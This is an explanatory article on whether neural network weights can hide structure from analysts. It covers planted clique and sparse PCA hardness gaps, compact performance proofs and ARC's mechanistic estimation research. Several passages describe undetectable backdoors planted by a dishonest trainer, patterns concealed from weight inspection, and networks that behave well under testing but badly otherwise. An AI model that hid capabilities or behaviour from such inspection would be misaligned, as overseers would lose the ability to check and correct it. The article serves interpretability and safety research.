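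Suppose there are d = 10,000 coordinates, the pattern involves k = 50 of them, and β is 1. An analyst with unlimited time could try all of the roughly 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 coordinates and look for a direction in which the variance is 2. Wrong candidates sometimes look good by accident, but the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of samples, so the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Ignoring constant factors, about k·log d, or 460, samples are enough in principle.

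A fast method can't try all the candidates. The simplest fast method measures the variance of each coordinate separately. A coordinate in the pattern has a variance of 1 + β/k, which is 1.02, and the others have a variance of 1. With N samples, each measured variance is off by about 1/√N, so detecting a difference of 1/k takes about k² samples, or 2,500. More sophisticated fast methods do somewhat better, but none is known to work with far fewer samples. Between 460 and 2,500 samples, the data determine the pattern, but no known efficient method recovers it.

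To apply this to a network, we can treat each sample as the incoming weights of one neuron. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons could contain 50 inputs whose weights tend to rise and fall together from neuron to neuron. This pattern would be too weak to cross the spectral threshold. An exhaustive search could find it, but would take far longer than the age of the universe.

### Why theorists believe the gap is real

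Nobody has proved that a fast method for the gap doesn't exist. Even a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't rule one out, because that question concerns the hardest instances of a problem, while planted problems concern typical ones. The hardness of sparse PCA is therefore an assumption, though several kinds of evidence support it.

The oldest is a link to the planted clique problem. The problem starts with a network of n points, where a coin toss decides whether each pair is connected. Then k points are chosen at random and all connected to one another, which makes them a clique. The largest clique that arises by chance has about 2·log₂ n members when n is very large. For a million points this formula gives 40, and a more exact calculation gives about 33. In principle, an analyst can identify a planted clique even if it is only slightly larger than this. But the known polynomial-time methods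 need cliques of about √n points, which is 1,000 here. Decades of work have not lowered that scale, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026).

*Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) showed how to turn a planted clique problem into a sparse PCA problem. A fast enough test for sparse PCA would therefore find cliques that theorists believe no fast method can find. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) showed that for very sparse patterns the gap remains even if someone finds a considerably better clique algorithm. "Very sparse" means well below the sixth root of the number of coordinates. That root is about 5 for 10,000 coordinates, so the second result does not support the example with 50.

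Theorists can also prove that whole families of methods fail. The most studied family is low-degree polynomials, which are sums of products of a few data entries each. Counting triangles in a network has degree 3, because each triangle depends on three possible connections. Many spectral tests also belong to the family. Suppose a symmetric 4,096×4,096 matrix has one outlier eigenvalue at 1.1 and the rest between −1 and 1. If we raise every eigenvalue to the 88th power and add the results, the outlier contributes more than all the others together. This sum is a polynomial of degree 88 in the matrix entries. Wein explains that polynomials with degree proportional to log n can imitate most of the best methods for such problems, and that they provably fail to find planted cliques much smaller than √n.

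*Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) lists planted clique, sparse PCA and many other problems whose thresholds this approach predicted correctly. "Correctly" must mean that the predictions match the best known algorithms, since the true thresholds are unknown.

### A pattern that the standard methods miss

For several years, theorists hoped to use low-degree polynomials as a general test of hardness. The low-degree conjecture stated roughly that if these polynomials fail on a suitably symmetric problem with some added noise, every efficient method fails. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version that covered slower algorithms. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then disproved the standard version for polynomial time.

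Three bits are enough to illustrate the idea behind such counterexamples. If two bits are drawn at random and the third is 1 exactly when they differ, any two of the three look like independent coin tosses, and the rule shows only in all three together. Similar rules can involve so many bits at once that no low-degree polynomial can be used to detect them. Yet Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, finds such rules quickly. Ordinarily a little noise is enough to stop it, which is why the conjecture required noise.

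Mao constructed random networks of points in which every small set of connections is perfectly random, and found a test that distinguishes them from truly random networks. The test picks a few points as anchors and records their connections to about √n other points. It multiplies these records together in many combinations and checks whether the resulting columns are independent in arithmetic modulo 2. The columns are almost always independent in a truly random network and almost always dependent in Mao's, even after a small fixed share of the connections has been replaced at random. The test's running time is proportional to the size of the data.

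This doesn't produce a better algorithm for planted clique or sparse PCA, and Mao suggests repairing the conjecture by excluding algebraic structure of this kind. But the result means that a weight matrix could pass every test of the usual type and still contain a pattern that an unusual test would detect at once.

Long-standing assumptions can also turn out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis states that solving Boolean satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) declares a related hypothesis about finding cliques dead as well. According to its bibliography, Pasin Manurangsi reissued a 2017 hardness result within two days of the refutation, changing "ETH-hardness" in the title to "Almost-ETH-hardness".

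Cryptographers still use the planted clique conjecture, which is about random networks. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), which appeared the month after the refutation, builds public-key encryption on the conjecture and a second assumption. In its version of the conjecture, no algorithm of a certain size, slightly more than polynomial, can tell the planted network from an ordinary one with an advantage above 1/3, for some clique size well below √n.

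That is a much weaker guarantee than pseudorandomness, which allows only a negligible advantage. Counting connections gives a tiny advantage. In a network of a million points, a planted clique of 100 adds about 2,475 connections to roughly 250 billion, a shift of 0.7% of the typical random variation. So a pattern that fits the conjecture can still leave slight traces, though they don't show where it is.

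### Where a network's update would fall

The table applies Wein's thresholds for sparse PCA to a square layer of width 4,096, for a rough comparison with the size of the update ΔW. Strength means the spectral norm of the pattern, as in the spectral tests, where an outlier appears at strength 1. The calculation leaves out constants and logarithms, and it assumes a single pattern that is spread over all the neurons and independent of W0.

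| Inputs in the pattern | Weakest strength recoverable with unlimited time | Weakest strength for known fast methods |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 |

A feature-learning update has a strength of order 1, so a fast method may be able to find its strongest parts. Its weaker parts could fall into the gap between the two columns if they involve only some of the inputs. There is no gap for a pattern spread over all the inputs, because spectral methods find it at the lowest strength at which any method could, however much computing power is available.

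The lazy update has a strength of only about 0.016 at this width, and even a pattern confined to a single input would need about 0.13 to be recoverable. In this simplified model, therefore, only someone with the seed can recover a lazy update, by subtracting the initial weights. Kilian's masks protect a single masked pair in the same way.

The comparison holds only when the update is treated as an unknown pattern. An analyst who has the training inputs knows much more about what to look for in a real lazy update. The learned function also isn't hidden, because the analyst can run the network.

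### Does an honest random draw rule out hiding?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under similar hardness assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give a network a hidden property that no efficient inspection of its weights can detect. Ordinary training differs from this in several ways, each of which gives some reason to expect less hiding.

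The software draws W0 without regard to the task, whereas a dishonest trainer can choose numbers that suit the property they want to hide. Wein notes that hiding a structure as well as possible may take an elaborate construction, which theorists call a "quiet planting". Gradient descent isn't designed to hide structure, and in wide feature-learning networks it often produces outliers that a spectral test can detect.

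But hiding a pattern doesn't always take skill. In the planted clique problem, someone picks the clique's members at random, without looking at the network, and simply connects every pair of them. If the clique is small enough, no fast method appears able to find it. The pattern in sparse PCA is planted just as simply. An honest trainer could therefore, in principle, hide something just as well by accident.

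Nobody holds a key after ordinary training, either. This makes sabotage less of a worry, because a hidden property is much more useful to an attacker who knows how to trigger it. But it doesn't make the network easier to understand, just as a planted clique doesn't become easier to find if the person who planted it forgets where it is.

An honest draw is very unlikely to give W0 a particular pattern chosen in advance, but W0 can still contain patterns that nobody put there. A random network of a million points has cliques of about 33 members by chance, but known fast methods typically find only cliques of about log₂ n, or 20, members. Random weights contain useful structure too. Ivan and Florian obtained digit classifiers by deleting weights from an otherwise untrained network. The conjecture in Dunbar and Aaronson's title concerns whether a rare property of a random network must always have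 a short explanation.

Gradient descent is fast, but a pattern it has learned can still be hard for an analyst to find. Gradient descent learned the pattern from millions of training examples, whereas the analyst has to find it in the weights without that information. Planting a pattern can be far easier than finding it, as in planted clique, where a computer can connect the 100 points almost instantly but may struggle to find them afterward.

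The strongest argument against hiding is that people can repeat ordinary training. With the seed, the data and the code, an analyst can regenerate W0, subtract it, and trace every training step to the examples that caused it. Planted problems become easy to solve with this kind of knowledge. Comparing the original random graph with the altered one reveals the clique, because every added edge joins two of its members. In sparse PCA, subtracting the original noise leaves only 50 nonzero columns. Obfuscation would likewise fail to hide a program if its author published the original code and every random number used to scramble it.

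But the analyst often can't do this, because companies that release a model's weights usually don't release the training data and seldom mention the seed. Pythia and OLMo are exceptions. Retraining a large model also costs about as much as training it did the first time, and the retrained Pythia-160M shows that different hardware can produce a different model. Without the seed, an outsider can't even check that the initial weights were really drawn at random.

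If a network's seed is public, an analyst can measure how much the random initialization conceals by searching the weights before and after subtracting what remains of the initialization, as Thamm and colleagues did with their small lazy network. This doesn't require settling any conjecture. In a language model whose initial weights W0 have almost entirely decayed, any pattern that remained hard to find would be hidden among numbers that training produced.

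## Proofs and estimates that must deal with the random part

An analyst who can't separate W0 from ΔW may still be able to calculate how a network behaves from its complete weights. The calculation must assume something about the numbers in which the analyst sees no pattern. A proof has to cover the worst case for those numbers, while an estimate can treat them as random, which works well if they are random but can be badly wrong if they aren't.

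### Proofs about a very small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention layer and no feedforward layers. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy, and used their understanding of the models to find them.

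The attention the models give a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, so 50 gets about 12 times as much as 48. The models then copy the numbers to their output in proportion to this attention, so they usually output the largest number.

One proof checks only simple inputs, each with at most three different numbers, because a model must get any other input right if it gets certain simple ones right. This takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input. Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the rest. Some also approximate the "direct path", by which the last number in the input affects the output without passing through the attention layer.

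| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with an approximate direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The direct path contributes almost nothing to the models' performance, but a loose bound on a small error in describing it makes the guarantee vacuous.

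### Why small errors compound

The difficulty comes from adding up many errors without knowing their signs. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each of size 0.001. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10. If the signs are random and independent, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use the signs still has to allow for a total of 10.

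The gap between the typical error and the worst-case error grows with every layer. Suppose each neuron adds up 10,000 inputs, multiplied by weights that are randomly +0.01 or −0.01. If each input has a random error of size 0.001, the neuron's own error is typically about 0.001 too, but it could be as large as 0.1. After three such layers, the typical error is still about 0.001, while a proof based on the worst case at each layer can only bound the error by 1,000.

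Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they analyzed attention. The matrix that determines how much attention each number gets is a product of several smaller matrices. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next largest is about 13, so a single direction describes the product very well. But when they approximated the smaller matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors stay small, but a shorter proof is supposed to avoid that computation.

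Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why random errors fail to compound. If so, unstructured numbers can be an obstacle to a proof even when they hide nothing, as in this work, where the researchers knew both the method their models used and every weight. It makes no difference to the proof whether these numbers are left over from W0 or come from training.

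Later researchers extended these proofs to transformers that perform modular addition and related operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations found by other means, since a good explanation should give a tight guarantee from a short proof.

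People wrote the earlier proofs by hand, which is impractical for large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's activity in several layers with one shared list of features. In its tests, the crosscoder's reconstruction became less faithful in deeper layers. A proof would have to bound everything the reconstruction misses, so automation alone doesn't keep errors from compounding.

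### Random until someone finds a pattern

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has built its research program on this idea. An estimator treats quantities as independent by default, and takes a connection between them into account once someone points it out. For the 10,000 errors, the default estimate of the total is zero, give or take 0.1. If someone shows that all the errors are positive, the estimate becomes 10.

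The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it works from a network's structure without assuming that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that takes n bits as input. A rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the program outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator adjusts only for the hundred inputs tried, so its estimate is 100/2ⁿ, or about one in ten million for n = 30.

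This seems unreasonable if the program does always output 1. ARC answers that there should then be a short explanation of why, and that the estimator will give the right answer once it has that explanation. The strict rule is meant for networks that behave well whenever someone tests them and badly at other times, so a mechanistic estimate doesn't rely on good behavior in a sample.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

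The approach works only if there is a findable reason whenever the default assumption fails. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that extreme coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

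Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

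A random circuit would have property P only by an extraordinary coincidence. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of all the strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability of none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has property P for an obvious reason, since its output ends in ones whenever its input ends in zeros. The conjecture is that any circuit with property P has it for some such reason, and that V can check the reason quickly.

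V doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the others. About 37% of such circuits have property P by chance, and there may be nothing more to say about them than that they leave the first n bits alone. V may then accept similar circuits that lack P. The conjecture is much weaker, and easier to believe, because it requires 99% rather than 100%. At 100%, V could not make such mistakes, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

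A trained network resembles a circuit with property P, because random weights almost never perform as well on a task. If true, the conjecture would support the hope that a network's success has an explanation of manageable length. It wouldn't prove this, because it covers only one property of one kind of circuit. ARC says it may lose faith that networks can be explained in this sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false.

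Even if the conjecture is true, explanations may be hard to find. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that has property P. π could contain the original circuit, the reason it has P, and the random numbers used in the obfuscation. V could then repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches the obfuscated circuit. Such a π is short and easy to check, but someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no practical way to find it.

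### Competing with sampling

ARC compares its estimators with sampling, the ordinary method of running a network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. With N samples, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC believes but has not proved the matching sampling principle, which is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well in about the same computing time if it is given a suitable explanation π. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights.

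An explanation could satisfy this trivially by containing the answer. ARC therefore requires the same π to work for a family of questions about the network, and measures the average error over randomly chosen questions.

In the version meant for practical use, a second algorithm has to produce the explanation. It may run for about as long as training and receives the same random seed, which determines W0 and the choice of training examples at each step. It therefore has all the information that an outsider with only the finished weights lacks.

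The Alignment Research Center gives an example where that information is necessary. Suppose a training procedure tries random sets of weights until it finds one whose average output is unusually high. The chosen weights have no structure that explains the high average. Someone who sees only the weights would therefore expect an ordinary average, unless they knew that the procedure had selected for a high one.

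ARC had also hoped that mechanistic estimators could always beat sampling by at least a small margin. To measure this, ARC added up an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows. For sampling, the sum behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit, and ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep it finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample and disproof found by an internal OpenAI model. The conjecture still holds in several cases, including some with random structure. The disproof doesn't affect the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators to do as well as sampling.

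### Predicting an untrained network

The simplest test case is a network that consists only of W0. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers. Its method uses the weights of a particular untrained network to estimate the network's average output over random Gaussian inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem about random networks instead averages over all possible weights for given inputs.

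The method keeps a statistical summary of how each layer's activity varies across inputs and calculates the next layer's summary from it, without ever running the network on an input. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the activity departs from one.

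Multiplying by each layer's weight matrix changes the cumulants by an exact formula. The activation function, such as ReLU, has no such simple formula, so the method approximates it with a series of polynomials and drops the terms that should be small.

A tiny network shows what can go wrong. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and computes

ReLU(0.5·ReLU(x₁) − 0.3·ReLU(x₂)).

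After the inner ReLUs, each value has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The weighted difference therefore has an average of 0.5·0.399 − 0.3·0.399 = 0.080 and a variance of 0.25·0.341 + 0.09·0.341 = 0.116. If this difference followed a bell curve, the average output of the outer ReLU would be 0.180. The true average is 0.156. The estimate is about 15% too high because a combination of just two ReLU values is far from a bell curve.

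In a wide random layer, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, so its activity approximately follows a bell curve. Higher cumulants correct most of the error in that approximation. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with width, so the method has to handle separately any term that involves the same neuron more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate handling and a related adjustment, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

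Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough ε.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256. With four hidden layers, it beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than 1/100 as much computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method was often slower than sampling because they had not optimized the code for the hardware.

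The new method's advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a switch that turns on only when a neuron's input exceeds 3, and estimated how often this happens. With the same amount of computation, sampling could run the network 5,695 times, so it would usually miss events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it was more accurate than every other method they tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than that limit.

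Randomness in the weights makes prediction easier in these networks, because it ensures that the terms the method drops are small. Worst-case proofs, by contrast, are harder when the weights are random. The method takes the weights as input, so it doesn't need the seed.

### A public contest with deeper networks

In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on ARC's algorithms. Entrants received the weights of untrained ReLU networks and had to predict the average activity of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed budget of operations. AIcrowd, which ran the contest, allowed any method, including sampling.

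Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey written with help from language models, describes the leading approaches. Several teams ran the networks on very evenly spaced inputs instead of random ones and skipped neurons that hardly ever fired. One team reduced the third-order error of cumulant propagation by 77%, but the error was still about eight times that from evenly spaced inputs.

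Wu and colleagues conjectured that the squared error of a Kth-order estimate grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. L/n was 1/64 in their networks with four hidden layers and 1/8 in Phase 1. By this formula, a third-order estimate would have 512 times the squared error in Phase 1. For Phase 2, which closed to entries on October 17, 2026, the organizers chose a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive. L/n is therefore 1/64 again.

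The Phase 1 networks had nothing hidden in them, and every weight came from a known distribution. Working out their average behavior from the weights was still harder than running them. So being unable to predict a deep network's behavior from its weights is not in itself evidence that something is hidden in them.

### Why the method fails after training

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares untrained networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The harder part is keeping the estimate accurate as training changes the weights.

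The method drops terms that training can make important. Suppose each of 10,000 neurons departs slightly from a bell curve, and each departure contributes 0.001 to the output. With random output weights, the contributions have random signs and add up to about 0.1. Training can set the output weights so that all the contributions have the same sign, which brings the total to 10. An estimator that assumes independence would then be wrong by a factor of about 100.

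The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied a simple case of this, a network with one very wide hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random initial values while training adjusts only the output weights. This is close to the lazy regime, because the hidden features don't change during training. Even here, ARC doesn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work. Its alternative is to record certain summary tables during training and use them as the explanation. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can do the rest. ARC reported partial progress for layers that are merely large.

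Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradient descent on their estimate of the loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as training makes the network less random.

### Describing trained weights as a typical random draw

ARC's main idea for trained networks is to update the explanation after every training step, so that it always indicates which unusual terms matter. The explanation could, for example, be a new probability distribution, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it.

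For example, suppose a trained 4,096×4,096 matrix consists of random noise left over from initialization plus one learned pattern of the form s·uvᵀ. The matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but 8,193 numbers are enough to specify the pattern. An estimator given those numbers could calculate the pattern's effect directly and treat the rest of the matrix as random, without having to remove or interpret the noise.

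ARC has made some progress on a related problem, estimating how often a group of random neurons are all active at once. It believes it can solve this, apart from some details, when the neurons' weights share one special direction. It has no general solution for weights with arbitrary correlations.

In a real network, the learned update also depends on the noise W0, as it did in the two-weight example. A distribution that treats them as independent would therefore describe networks that don't work, so the explanation has to include how they are related.

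The Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out another problem with this idea, involving one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a network first applies a one-way function to its own weights and then uses the result, y, in the rest of its computation. The weights could look completely random even if y is very special, such as a long string of zeros. Describing the weights as random would miss what is special about y. A shorter description of the weights that uses y would require working backward from y to the weights, which the one-way function prevents. ARC concludes that the explanation may have to describe y instead of the weights, and that its proposal doesn't work quite as stated.

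Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a network. But the example shows that weights can look like random noise even when the computation depends on their exact values. An analyst would have to know which intermediate result to look at.

### Following the training run

A trained network's weights could in principle be obfuscated, so ARC wants to record structure as training creates it. Even with a complete record of the run, ARC would still have to turn millions of small changes into an explanation that an estimator can use.

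The Alignment Research Center suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs that all produce the network. The first would be the short training program with its seed, and each later one would be longer but faster to run. The center calls these ideas half-baked and doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial example of identifying structure and passing it to an estimator. It says that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

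The most detailed public criticism of the plan comes from a researcher who left ARC in January 2025 because he had come to doubt the plan. One of his objections concerns the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to one another. Mathematicians widely believe it, but he and his colleagues could find no simple reason why it should be true. ARC therefore has to assume either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has overlooked the reason.

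He was more worried about facts that a network learns from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of its weights can explain those events. Anyone explaining the model has to accept some such facts without further reason. But if they also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a plain fact, their explanation is useless for finding deception. He saw no principled way to decide which facts to accept.

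The more recent answer from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to separate the data from the network's computation. An estimator may learn about the world from samples, preferably as simple facts such as which name follows which, but it must derive the network's behavior from those facts and the weights. ARC justifies this difference by noting that training has optimized the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized the outside world in this way. This rule is clearer than before, but ARC says it has spent very little time on the details.

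The critic also feared that a search for explanations would waste effort deriving theories that the model never learned. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. ARC now plans to build a single explanation, about as large as the model itself, of the model's learned structure. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, and the estimator would handle them by using more computation. In effect, nobody would have to explain the random part of the weights, provided that treating it as random gives accurate predictions.

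One practical objection is that companies often build new models by further training an existing one. If nobody recorded the original run, an explanation can't cover the training from the beginning. The critic thought ARC might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch. He put the chance that the full plan will work at about zero. ARC's executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers at about 10%, and thinks there is a good chance of finding out within a year if the plan is going to fail.
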